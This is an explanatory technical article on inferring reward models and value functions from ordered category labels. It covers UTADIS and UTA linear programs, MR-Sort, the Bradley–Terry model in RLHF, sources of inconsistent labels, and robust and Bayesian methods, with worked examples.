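# Learning reward models from categorical human ratings and detecting inconsistent labels

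## What does a category label reveal about what a rater values?

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that scores the behaviour of another system, such as a chatbot's answers or a robot's movements. Developers train that other system to earn high scores. They use this method when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour, so the scores have to come from people's judgements of examples. One of the simplest ways to judge an example is to put it in one of several ordered classes, such as "bad", "acceptable" and "good". Learning from such labels means inferring the values that would explain how a person sorted the examples. It also means noticing when no coherent values would explain the sorting, either because somebody made a mistake or because the proposed explanation is too crude.

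Decision analysts studied this problem first and called it preference disaggregation. To learn how a credit officer weighs income against debt, an analyst has the officer sort some past loan applications into categories, then infers the trade-off from the result instead of asking for percentages. Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek (2022), in *Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting*, call UTADIS the most popular method of this kind, with uses ranging from credit risk to supplier classification. In machine learning, White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had raters put trajectories (stretches of a simulated robot's behaviour, for instance) into classes and learned a reward model from those classes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the same kind of label.

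The thing a rater judges is an *item*: a loan application, a trajectory, an answer. A *criterion* is a measured aspect of the item on which more is better, such as accuracy. A *value function* turns an item's criteria into one number. In UTADIS it is a sum with one term per criterion:

$$U(a) = u_1(g_1(a)) + u_2(g_2(a)) + \dots + u_m(g_m(a))$$

Here $g_j(a)$ is the performance of item $a$ on criterion $j$, and $u_j$ is a non-decreasing function that converts performance into a contribution. The worst performance on each criterion contributes zero, and the contributions of the best performances across all criteria add up to one. A criterion's *weight* is the most it can contribute. In the simplest case, every $u_j$ is a straight line and the value is a weighted average.

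A reward model for a language model serves as the value function but has no named criteria. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual construction. The network condenses a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and a final layer multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds the results. Formally, this is also a weighted sum, but the coefficients apply to unnamed internal features, so nobody can tell from them how much accuracy counts.

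### Four forms of judgement

| Form | What the rater judges | Example | What it implies about value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category label | one item | "acceptable" | the value lies between two boundaries |
| Numerical score | one item | 7 out of 10 | the value is about 7, on a scale with equal steps |
| Pairwise comparison | two items | "A is better than B" | A probably has the higher value |
| Graded comparison | two items | "A is slightly better than B" | A has the higher value, by a small margin |

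Ratings on a short scale can be category labels or numerical scores, depending on how the developer uses them. The five-point scale in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which runs from "very poor" to "excellent", could serve as either. A regression model that minimises squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. If the developer treats the five points as categories, only their order matters. Finer scales require a precision that raters may not have. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still pick the better of two answers with confidence.

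Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected several of these forms on the same answers. Each rater first scored two answers separately on five-point scales, then chose one of six graded comparisons, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or a seventh option, "Neither response is valid". The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted raters to look for small differences.

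According to Lambert, developers most commonly reduce a graded comparison to a winner and a loser before training, which discards the grade. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, keep the grade by dividing the difference between two rewards into intervals such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". A graded comparison is then a category label on that difference, and its model is closely related to the one for single items.

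### The threshold model

For single items, the standard assumption is that the rater has a value function in mind, or acts as if they had, and cuts its scale at fixed points called *thresholds*. With categories numbered from worst to best, an item gets category $k$ when

$$t_{k-1} \le U(a) < t_k$$

Three categories need two thresholds, one between "bad" and "acceptable" and one between "acceptable" and "good". In this version, an item's value to the rater fully determines its label, whereas in a probabilistic version an item near a threshold can get the label on either side of it.

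In this example, a rater judges answers on accuracy and clarity, each measured from 0 to 10. The two thresholds are 4 and 7. The table shows four answers, their labels, and the value of each answer under two candidate weights for accuracy, with the remaining weight on clarity.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Label | Value if accuracy weighs 0.7 | Value if accuracy weighs 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
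| A | 9 | 4 | good | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| B | 5 | 9 | acceptable | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| C | 6 | 4 | acceptable | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| D | 2 | 8 | bad | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Labels in different categories imply an order. A is "good" and B is "acceptable", so a threshold lies between them and A must have the higher value. This narrows down the weights. If accuracy has weight $w$ and clarity has weight $1-w$, then $9w + 4(1-w)$ must exceed $5w + 9(1-w)$, which holds only when $w$ is greater than 5/9, or about 0.56. The two labels therefore show that the rater gives accuracy more weight than clarity, even though the rater never mentioned weights. With more items and criteria, a linear program can handle these constraints. The labels of B and D don't narrow down the weights, because B beats D on both criteria and would come out ahead under any weights.

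When two items get the same label, the label doesn't show which one the rater prefers. B and C are both "acceptable", and the two candidate weights reproduce all four labels but rank B and C in opposite orders. The rater may still prefer one of them. In Wang and colleagues' data, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal. The number of ordered pairs in a batch of labels therefore depends on how the rater spreads the items across categories. Nine items split evenly among three categories give 27 ordered pairs out of 36, while nine items all labeled "acceptable" give none.

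A category label also shows how good the rater thinks an answer is in absolute terms. A rater who can only compare answers cannot say, as White and colleagues put it, "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) study systems that generate several answers and show the user the one with the highest reward. If every candidate is poor, a system whose reward model learned only from comparisons will still show the least bad one. In their experiments, the number of such failures more than doubled as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32.

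Their remedy is to add an option to reject all the answers, which restores a single threshold to the comparison. They set the reward of rejection at zero. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks it over rejecting everything, and a positive reward means "acceptable". Rho and Lee let the threshold vary with the prompt, since a rater may forgive a small error in a poem but not in a factual answer. Category labels in general are likewise "absolute" only relative to the rater's own standard for that sort of item, which may differ from one sort to another.

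### Standard RLHF and the Bradley–Terry model

Developers train most reward models for chatbots on pairwise comparisons, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it on human-written answers, and proceeds in three steps.

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues give the reason for asking this way: comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The winner need not be any good. As Lambert notes, it is only better than the alternatives shown, and every one of them may be wrong.
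2. Developers fit a reward model to the choices.
3. They then adjust the language model, which in this role goes by the name of *policy*, so that its answers earn more reward. A penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Without it the policy may drift towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model and are no better for the user.

The second step needs an assumption about how choices depend on reward, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

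$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. It gives one half when the rewards are equal and approaches one as the gap grows, so raters may choose the worse answer, but they do so less often when the gap is wide. For each comparison in the data, the training loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

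Suppose the reward model currently gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons, which widens gaps that agree with the raters' choices and narrows or reverses gaps that do not.

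Raising both rewards by 100 leaves the gap at 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons determine only differences in reward. Because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, even adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt wouldn't change the loss. A reward of 2 for an answer to one prompt and 1 for an answer to another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better.

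The threshold model has a similar ambiguity, but it does less harm. Adding 100 to every value and every threshold leaves all the labels unchanged. Because this shift can't move an item across a threshold, a "bad" item stays bad, whereas the Bradley–Terry model has no threshold below which an item counts as bad. UTADIS removes the threshold model's ambiguity by fixing the scale to run from zero to one.

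### Where contradictory labels may come from

Both models assume that the judgements come from a single set of values. The Bradley–Terry model allows for occasional choices that don't fit those values, but the all-or-nothing threshold model does not. Under the threshold model, labels contradict each other when no value function of the assumed kind, with any thresholds, reproduces all of them. The clearest case is a *dominance violation*, in which an item gets a lower category than another even though it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016), a paper on the family of methods that includes UTADIS, assumes that this does not happen. With real raters it may happen, for at least four reasons.

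One is a slip, where the rater misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button and would change the label if somebody pointed it out. A slip does not always make the labels inconsistent. If D, with its accuracy of 2, had received "acceptable" by accident, the four labels above would still be consistent, with a lower threshold for "acceptable".

The rater's standard may also drift. Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" gradually rises from 4 to 6 during an afternoon, while accuracy keeps its weight of 0.7. An answer with accuracy 6 and clarity 5 has a value of 5.7, so the rater now labels it "bad". In the morning, the rater labelled answer C "acceptable", although it was less clear and no more accurate. Both labels were correct under the threshold the rater was using at the time. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a rater's preferences as an open question in RLHF.

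In other cases the rater is consistent and the value function is too simple. A rater who wants a minimum of both accuracy and clarity might label an answer "bad" if it scores 9 on one and 1 on the other, whichever way round, and "acceptable" if it scores 5 on both. No weighted average of the scores can reproduce these labels. Whatever the weights, the values of the two lopsided answers average exactly 5, the value of the balanced answer, so they cannot both be below it. Curves that flatten out at high scores would solve the problem, because extra accuracy would then no longer make up for a lack of clarity.

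Finally, the labels may come from several people. A second rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.2 would call B "good" and A "acceptable", the reverse of the first rater's labels. Each rater's labels are consistent on their own, but no single weight fits the pooled labels, because it would have to be both above and below 5/9. Raters may also share the same weights but differ in strictness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements people make under instructions and time pressure and within a cultural context, and says that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

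The same contradiction can fit all four explanations. Suppose a rater labels an answer with accuracy 8 and clarity 3 "good", and another with accuracy 9 and clarity 4 "acceptable". The rater may have made a mistake or grown stricter between the two. The labels may have come from two different people. Or the first answer may have had a quality that neither criterion measures, such as a considerate tone. Deleting the inconsistent label makes sense if it was a mistake, but if tone was the reason, deleting it would remove the only evidence that tone matters to the rater.

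## How can weights be computed from a few rated examples?

With two criteria and three labels, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to compute the weights. Suppose a rater judges answers on accuracy and courtesy, each scored from 0 to 10, and the value of an answer is $w$ times its accuracy plus $(1-w)$ times its courtesy.

| Answer | Accuracy | Courtesy | Label | Value | Value at $w = 0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
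| A | 9 | 2 | good | $2 + 7w$ | 6.55 |
| B | 5 | 8 | acceptable | $8 - 3w$ | 6.05 |
| C | 8 | 1 | bad | $1 + 7w$ | 5.55 |

A is in a higher category than B, so $2 + 7w > 8 - 3w$, which means $w > 0.6$. B is in a higher category than C, so $8 - 3w > 1 + 7w$, which means $w < 0.7$. Any weight between 0.6 and 0.7 therefore reproduces the labels. At $w = 0.65$, the thresholds can be set at 5.8 and 6.3, and the analyst can then classify answers the rater has never seen. For example, an answer with 6 on both criteria has a value of 6 and is classified as "acceptable".

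Three labels narrow $w$ down this far only because the rater happened to see these particular answers. A scores one point more than C on both criteria, so its value is one point higher whatever $w$ is, and B's value has to fall between the two.

Doing this by hand would be tedious for fifty items and ten criteria, but each label would still become one or two inequalities between unknown numbers.

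### UTA: value functions from a ranking

Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos (1982), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, introduced UTA (*utilités additives*), a method that uses linear programming to infer an additive value function from a ranking of example items. Linear programming minimises a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints that are also weighted sums. Siskos, Grigoroudis and Matsatsinis (2016), in *UTA Methods*, trace the idea to the 1950s, when Charnes and colleagues fitted a linear formula for executive pay to existing salaries and pairwise comparisons.

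The examples can be past decisions, a sample of the items awaiting a decision, or invented items that are easy to judge. The rater ranks them as wholes, and the analyst looks for the function $u_j$ of each criterion, which decision analysts call a *marginal value function*. These functions can be curved, so UTA builds each one from straight segments, which allows it to use linear programming.

To do so, the analyst cuts the scale of each criterion into intervals, for instance 0 to 5 and 5 to 10 for accuracy. The unknowns are the *increments* $d_{j,s}$, where $d_{j,s}$ is the value an item gains by crossing interval $s$ on criterion $j$. An answer with an accuracy of 8 has crossed the whole of the first interval and three fifths of the second, so accuracy contributes $d_{1,1} + 0.6\,d_{1,2}$ to its value. In general, for a performance $x$ that lies in interval $s$, between the breakpoints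 $g_j^{s-1}$ and $g_j^{s}$,

$$u_j(x) = d_{j,1} + \dots + d_{j,s-1} + \frac{x - g_j^{s-1}}{g_j^{s} - g_j^{s-1}}\; d_{j,s}$$

The item's performance is known, so the fraction is a known number, and the value of every item is a weighted sum of the unknown increments even when the curve is not a straight line. The requirement that a function never decreases means that all its increments are zero or more. The normalisation, which gives the best possible item a value of one, means that the increments of all the criteria add up to one. The weight of a criterion is the sum of its own increments.

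Two segments per criterion are enough to reproduce the labels of the rater who wants a minimum of both accuracy and clarity, which no weighted average could do. If the lower half of each criterion's scale adds 0.4 to an answer's value and the upper half adds 0.1, an answer with 5 on both criteria has a value of 0.8. An answer with 9 on one and 1 on the other has $0.4 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.56$, whichever criterion has the 9. A threshold at 0.7 puts the balanced answer in "acceptable" and both lopsided ones in "bad".

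In UTA, the constraints come from neighbouring items in the ranking. If the rater prefers one item to the next, the preferred item's value must be higher by at least a small margin $\delta$. If the rater ranks them equal, their values must be equal. When the rater prefers $a$ to $b$ more strongly than $b$ to $c$, the analyst can also require the difference in value between $a$ and $b$ to exceed that between $b$ and $c$.

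*UTA Methods & Applications* (Siskos, 2018) gives the example of a commuter who ranks five ways of getting to work by price, travel time and the chance of a seat. A suburban train comes first, two metro routes tie for second, the bus follows, and the taxi is last. With a margin of 0.05, one solution that reproduces the ranking exactly gives price a weight of 0.5, time 0.1 and comfort 0.4. The entire weight for price comes from lowering the fare from 30 to 16 monetary units, so a fare below 16 adds no further value. The entire weight for comfort comes from the last step, from a great chance of a seat to a guaranteed one, which only the taxi offers. Comfort therefore gets a large weight even though the commuter ranked the most comfortable option last. The ranking doesn't require that weight, since other value functions fit equally well.

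### UTADIS: value functions from category labels

The 1982 paper discussed a version for two categories, "accepted" and "rejected". UTADIS extends it to any number of ordered categories. It keeps the increments but compares items with thresholds instead of with their neighbours, and the thresholds are also unknowns.

With $q$ categories, again numbered from worst to best, $t_k$ is the threshold at the top of category $k$. Each item gets two error variables. The variable $e_a^{+}$ is the amount by which the value of item $a$ falls short of the category the rater gave it, and $e_a^{-}$ is the amount by which it overshoots. The linear program is

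$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_a \left(e_a^{+} + e_a^{-}\right) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & U(a) + e_a^{+} \ge t_{k-1} && \text{for each item } a \text{ in a category } k > 1 \\
& U(a) - e_a^{-} \le t_k - \delta && \text{for each item } a \text{ in a category } k < q \\
& t_k \ge t_{k-1} + \delta && \text{for } k = 2, \dots, q-1 \\
& \textstyle\sum_{j,s} d_{j,s} = 1, \quad d_{j,s} \ge 0, \quad e_a^{+},\, e_a^{-} \ge 0
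\end{aligned}
$$

The value of an item in a middle category has a lower and an upper bound. An item in the best category has only a lower bound, and one in the worst has only an upper bound. If the minimum violation of these bounds is zero, some value function and set of thresholds reproduce every label. If it is above zero, no value function of the assumed form can reproduce every label with the chosen margin.

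The margin $\delta$ is needed because linear programs can't handle strict inequalities. Without it, $w = 0.6$ would count as a solution to the example with A, B and C, even though A and B would both have a value of 6.2, so no threshold could separate them. Dividing the scores by ten puts the example on the UTADIS scale, and a margin of 0.01 then narrows the range of permitted weights from 0.6–0.7 to 0.61–0.69.

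A fourth label shows what the error variables do. Suppose the rater also calls an answer D, with accuracy 4 and courtesy 9, "good". D has a higher value than B only if $w$ is below 0.5, but A has a higher value than B only if $w$ is above 0.6, so some error is unavoidable. If we ignore the small margin, the program gives a weight of about 0.58. A and D then both have a value of 6.08 on the original scale, which becomes the threshold for "good", and B has a value of 6.25, which is 0.17 too high for "acceptable". The whole error falls on B, even though the labels were consistent before D was added, because the program minimizes the total error and a small error on B adds less to that total than moving A or D would. This doesn't show that the rater mislabelled B.

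These programs are small. With thirty answers, four criteria of three segments each, and three categories, a program has 12 increments, 2 thresholds and 60 error variables, and an ordinary laptop can solve it almost instantly.

The resulting weights need careful interpretation because a criterion's weight depends on where its scale begins and ends. Analysts often use the worst and best performances in the data as the endpoints. Suppose a rater's weight for accuracy is 0.65 on the full scale, but no answer scores below 5 on accuracy, while courtesy covers the full range. On the shortened scale, the weight for accuracy drops to 0.48, although the rater would still trade accuracy for courtesy at the same rate. This is likely one reason why *From Preference Elicitation to Explaining Decisions* (Ouerdane, 2022) describes asking people directly how important each criterion is as bad practice, since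 a person asked for a percentage is unlikely to have a particular scale in mind.

### Choosing among many criteria

A credit file or a supplier record may list dozens of criteria, and a rater probably attends to only a few of them. Fitting all of them to a handful of judgements invites overfitting, in which a function reproduces the examples and does badly on new items. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, add a penalty for complexity, so that the program chooses the criteria and fits the value function at the same time. In simplified notation, they minimise

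$$C \times (\text{total error}) \;+\; p\,\varphi \;+\; \sum_j b_j$$

The variable $b_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is in the value function and 0 otherwise, so the last term counts the criteria used. The number $\varphi$ is the largest difference between neighbouring increments on any criterion. It measures how sharply the marginal functions bend, and it is zero when they are all straight lines. The analyst sets $C$ and $p$. A large $C$ favours fitting the judgements over keeping the function simple, while a very small $C$ can reduce the function to a single criterion. A large $p$ favours straight lines, even if the function then needs more criteria.

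The method is tried on an invented problem in which an expert makes eight pairwise comparisons among ten suppliers, each described by ten environmental and business criteria. Each criterion is divided into five segments, which gives fifty unknown increments. The comparisons are consistent, so the error term drops out and only the trade-off between the two kinds of complexity remains. Depending on $p$, one of three value functions has the lowest penalty. The table gives the penalty for each, calculated from the reported values of $\varphi$, with the lowest in each row in bold.

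| $p$ | Two criteria, $\varphi = 0.071$ | Three criteria, $\varphi = 0.005$ | Four criteria, $\varphi = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **2.71** | 3.05 | 4 |
| 100 | 9.10 | **3.50** | 4 |
| 250 | 19.75 | 4.25 | **4** |

The two-criterion function uses the supplier's green image and its pollution. The four-criterion function is a plain weighted average that adds quality management and life-cycle cost. All three functions reproduce the expert's comparisons perfectly, so the choice between them depends on how strongly the analyst prefers to avoid bends in the function.

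To investigate which criteria the expert used, Zhou and colleagues also list every set of criteria that reproduces the comparisons and contains no unnecessary member. They find 17 such sets. Pollution is in 13 of them, so they infer that the expert probably considered it. It remains the most frequent criterion when they cut the scales into four or six segments instead of five. Green image is in only three sets, so by the same reasoning the expert probably ignored it. But the selection model, which penalises complexity, includes green image at every setting of $p$. The two methods therefore disagree about green image, and neither can be checked against a true answer because the problem is invented.

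The recommendations are somewhat more stable than the explanations, since the same four suppliers rank highest under all three functions. However, supplier 2 ranks first under the two-criterion and three-criterion functions, even though none of the expert's eight comparisons involves it. Its rank is based entirely on extrapolation, so the obvious next step would be to ask the expert about it directly.

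The model takes pairwise comparisons, but its penalty applies only to the value function, so the UTADIS constraints could replace the comparisons. Zhou and colleagues report that Doumpos added a penalty on the size of the parameters to UTADIS and got better results than plain UTADIS in computational experiments.

### MR-Sort: when criteria cannot make up for each other

In an additive value function, greater accuracy can make up for a lack of courtesy as long as more accuracy still adds value. But a reviewer may require an answer to meet a minimum standard of courtesy before considering anything else.

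The majority-rule sorting model, or MR-Sort, replaces trade-offs with votes. Each category above the lowest has a *cut-off profile*, a list with one required score per criterion. An item reaches the category if the criteria on which it meets the required score carry enough weight together. Writing $b_j^k$ for the score that category $k$ requires on criterion $j$, the condition is

$$\sum_{j\,:\,g_j(a)\, \ge\, b_j^k} w_j \;\ge\; \lambda$$

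where $\lambda$ is the majority level, and the item gets the highest category whose condition it meets. The model is a simplified descendant of ELECTRE TRI, an older method that also compares items with boundary profiles and can give a criterion a veto. By how much an item passes or misses a cut-off makes no difference. In an example of Ouerdane's, a journalist sorts six cars with a closely related rule. The most expensive car still counts as "good", because its acceleration and braking meet the standard, and it would stay there if its price doubled.

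MR-Sort can also reproduce the labels of A, B and C. With weights of 0.5 each and a majority level of 1, both criteria must be met. "Acceptable" requires an accuracy of at least 5 and a courtesy of at least 2, and "good" requires an accuracy of at least 9 and a courtesy of at least 2. A is then "good", B is "acceptable", and C is "bad" because its courtesy is below 2.

The two models classify an answer with accuracy 10 and courtesy 1 differently. The weighted average makes it "good", because every weight between 0.6 and 0.7 gives it a higher value than A, while the MR-Sort rule makes it "bad" because it misses the minimum for courtesy. We can't tell from the three labels which model describes the rater better, but a label for this extra answer would be strong evidence against one of them. The weights also mean different things. In the additive model, 0.65 determines how much accuracy makes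 up for a loss of courtesy. In this MR-Sort rule, any positive weights would work, because an answer has to meet the minimums for both accuracy and courtesy to be "good".

MR-Sort is harder to fit because its cut-offs are unknown, and a small change in one can make an item's value jump. In UTADIS, a small change in an increment changes the values of items only a little, and the program can move towards the optimum. In MR-Sort, raising a cut-off from 8.1 to 8.4 changes nothing if no item scores between the two, but once the cut-off passes an item's score, the item loses the whole weight of that criterion. The program therefore needs a yes-or-no variable for each combination of item, criterion and profile to record whether the item meets the cut-off. With 100 items, five criteria and two profiles, that can mean 1,000 variables, compared with ten in the supplier example. The number of possible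 combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a solver may have to search through a large share of them.

Ouerdane reports that exact methods of this kind could solve only toy problems. A heuristic by Sobrie and colleagues can handle large datasets but doesn't guarantee the best solution. Her group worked on non-compensatory sorting, a broader family in which any list of sufficient combinations of criteria can replace the weights, and translated the problem into logical formulas for specialised solvers. One translation needs variables for every combination of criteria, which means 1,024 combinations for ten criteria and more than a million for twenty. Another avoids this by comparing pairs of items from different categories, and its size grows with the square of the number of items.

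The group also proved that the broader problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. That result doesn't automatically apply to MR-Sort. MR-Sort is much easier if analysts fix the cut-offs in advance, for example because a bank already has a minimum income for each risk class. Only the weights and the majority level are then unknown, and the problem is a linear program again. Analysts can also infer the cut-offs separately from the weights. Frikha, Chabchoub and Martel mention a 2002 procedure by Ngo The and Mousseau that does this for ELECTRE TRI, using labelled examples.

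### Known criteria, monotone preferences and no interaction

UTADIS and MR-Sort both begin with a table of scores, so someone has to know the criteria and score every item on them. A loan application already lists income and debt, but scoring a chatbot's answer for accuracy takes judgement, and any error in that score carries over into the weights. Siskos and colleagues ask for a family of criteria that leaves out nothing relevant, but the program can't check whether the analyst has done this. If a rater responds to an answer's tone and tone is not in the table, the program may give extra weight to whichever listed criterion tends to correlate with it. Criteria selection doesn't help because it can only remove criteria from the list.

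Preferences also have to be monotone, meaning that a higher score never makes an item worse. Length breaks this rule, since an answer can be too short or too long. If the analyst knows the ideal length, Despotis and Zopounidis modify UTA by splitting the scale at that length, so that the function can rise before it and fall after it. Other researchers have developed methods to infer non-monotone functions from the judgements, and Ouerdane's group has extended MR-Sort to criteria with a single best value somewhere in the middle.

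The additive model also assumes that criteria don't interact. Raising courtesy from 2 to 8 must add the same value to an accurate answer as to a false one, although a rater may find politeness worthless, or even misleading, when the content is wrong. Criteria also interact in the journalist's rule for cars, under which a car is "good" if it does well on either cost or acceleration and on either braking or road holding.

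No additive function can follow this rule, as four cars illustrate. The first does well only on cost and braking, and the second only on acceleration and road holding, so both are "good". The third does well only on cost and acceleration, and the fourth only on braking and road holding, so both fall short. If each criterion has just one high and one low score, the first two cars' values add up to the same total as the last two cars' values, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. MR-Sort's weights can't follow the rule either, because the two pairs also have the same total votes.

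Zhou and colleagues describe several extensions of UTA that allow interactions between criteria. For example, Greco and colleagues add bonus and penalty terms for criteria that reinforce or weaken each other. But ten criteria form 45 pairs, so a model that allows an interaction for every pair has at least 45 more unknowns to infer from the same few labels.

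## How closely do the labels determine the weights?

Labels usually leave a good deal of room. In the example with answers A, B and C, every weight for accuracy between 0.6 and 0.7 reproduces the three labels, and the thresholds can vary too. If $t_1$ is the threshold for "acceptable" and $t_2$ the threshold for "good", the labels require only that

$$1+7w \;<\; t_1 \;\le\; 8-3w \;<\; t_2 \;\le\; 2+7w$$

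where the expressions in $w$ are the values of C, B and A. All the combinations of $w$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ that meet this condition form the *compatible set*. With curved marginal functions the set is harder to picture, but the definition is the same: it contains every value function, with its thresholds, that reproduces all the labels. A further label can shrink the set or leave it unchanged, and a label that contradicts the others empties it.

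Members of the set can put the same new item in different categories. An answer with 6 on both accuracy and courtesy has a value of 6 whatever the weight, and yet it can end up anywhere:

| $w$ | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | Category of the answer (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 6.10 | 6.30 | bad |
| 0.65 | 5.80 | 6.30 | acceptable |
| 0.69 | 5.90 | 5.95 | good |

All three rows reproduce the labels of A, B and C, even the last, which looks contrived because it leaves very little of the scale for "acceptable". So a fairly precise weight doesn't guarantee a definite verdict. The uncertainty here comes mostly from the thresholds, which can lie anywhere in the gaps between the labelled answers.

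### Necessary and possible assignments

Some items get the same category under every member of the compatible set, and that category is called a *necessary* assignment for the item. A category is a *possible* assignment if at least one member puts the item there.

An answer with accuracy 10 and courtesy 1 is necessarily "good" because it has a higher value than A at every compatible weight. Answer D from the earlier example, with accuracy 4 and courtesy 9, always has a lower value than B, so it can be "bad" or "acceptable" but never "good". A new label is consistent with the old ones exactly when it is one of the item's possible assignments. The analyst can therefore find the possible assignments by adding each label to the UTADIS program in turn and checking whether the minimum error is still zero.

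These terms come from *robust ordinal regression*, which draws conclusions from all the compatible value functions instead of one. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (Grillo and Zappalà, 2026) traces the method to a 2008 paper by Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński on rankings.

Dias, Mousseau and colleagues (2002) had already applied the idea to sorting in *An aggregation/disaggregation approach to obtain robust conclusions with ELECTRE TRI*. For each item, they compute the worst and best category it can get under any acceptable parameters. They fix the boundary profiles and leave out vetoes so that linear programs suffice. The rater can give a range, such as "acceptable or good", or state that one group of criteria counts at least as much as another. After each round, the analyst shows the rater every item's worst and best category, with parameter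 values that lead to each, and the rater adds or revises judgements. In ELECTRE TRI, the range from an item's worst to best category can include a middle category that no acceptable parameters produce.

Dias and colleagues contrast this with what they call the descriptive view, typical of machine learning, in which models count as equivalent if they explain the examples equally well. The three rows above are equivalent in that sense. A rater who saw how they classify (6, 6) would probably reject at least one of them, thereby supplying a fourth label.

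### Choosing one function

Analysts often need a single function anyway. A common choice is the *most discriminating* one, which keeps items in different categories as far apart as possible. The program finds it by maximizing the margin $\delta$ instead of fixing it in advance. In the example, A's value exceeds B's by $10w-6$ and B's exceeds C's by $7-10w$. The smaller of these gaps is largest at $w = 0.65$, where both are 0.5.

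That determines the weight but not the thresholds. If the margin applies on both sides of each threshold, the thresholds fall in the middle of the gaps, at 5.8 and 6.3, and the answer (6, 6) is "acceptable". This is also a *central* solution, since 0.65, 5.8 and 6.3 are the averages over the compatible set. But few users would notice that the UTADIS program above requires a margin only below each threshold. The model in *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (Li, Zhang and Pedrycz, 2024), which maximises the margin while tolerating some errors, does the same. With these one-sided constraints, maximising the margin raises the thresholds to 6.05 and 6.55, the values of B and A, and (6, 6) becomes "bad".

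The analyst can also draw many members of the compatible set at random and report how often each category comes up. For the example, the shares can be calculated exactly:

| Accuracy | Courtesy | Bad | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 6 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 4 | 9 | 64% | 36% | 0% |

This is more informative than a list of possible categories, and it makes the one-sided solution's rating of "bad" for (6, 6) look like an outlier. But it assumes that all combinations of weight and thresholds compatible with the labels are equally likely, and the labels don't support this assumption.

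### A probability for every function

Bayesian methods make that assumption explicit and let the analyst change it. They start from a *prior*, a probability distribution over value functions and thresholds before any labels come in, and update it:

$$p(U, t \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; p(\text{labels} \mid U, t)\; p(U, t)$$

The result is the *posterior*, which is uniform over the compatible set unless the prior favours some functions or the model allows for rater mistakes. If the model allows for mistakes, a function that disagrees with one label becomes less probable but remains possible.

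Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Preference Construction*, using pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model. They compared it with a method that sampled the compatible set uniformly, after dropping comparisons where necessary to make the rest consistent. Using eight real datasets of 14 to 118 items, they simulated raters with known value functions and gave each method 20 to 80 comparisons. In some runs they reversed up to 30% of the comparisons, choosing the pairs that were closest in value. They scored each method by the share of all pairs that its inferred functions ordered correctly.

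When no comparisons were reversed, uniform sampling scored higher on seven of the eight datasets, though only one difference exceeded 0.01. With 10% of the comparisons reversed, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead on all eight, and with 30% reversed it led by 0.017 to 0.057. The advantage of the Bayesian method is therefore that it handles labeling mistakes better.

Grillo and Zappalà reach a more favourable result in a harder setting. Their rater ranks three to five items at a time and places blank cards between neighbouring items, using more cards for a bigger difference, so each answer is a graded comparison. The model treats the number of cards as an ordered category of the difference in value and learns the thresholds between categories. They simulated raters across 768 configurations, with up to 50 items and nine criteria. The table gives the average results after a single session,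 when the methods have very little data.

| Method | Pairs in the right order | True best item ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable function | 0.792 | 0.404 |
| Sample from the posterior | 0.748 | 0.330 |
| Most discriminating function | 0.750 | 0.253 |
| Uniform sample of the compatible set | 0.718 | 0.267 |

The most discriminating function sits at a corner of the compatible set and gives zero weight to about 80% of its components. It fits the stated comparisons sharply but is the worst at finding the best item. Uniform sampling's share of correct pairs drops from 0.798 with three criteria to 0.663 with nine. With nine criteria and so few answers, the compatible set is very large, and most of its members have little in common with the rater's true function. The scores for the two samples are averages over all their members, including those far from the true function, which probably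 puts the samples at some disadvantage against single functions.

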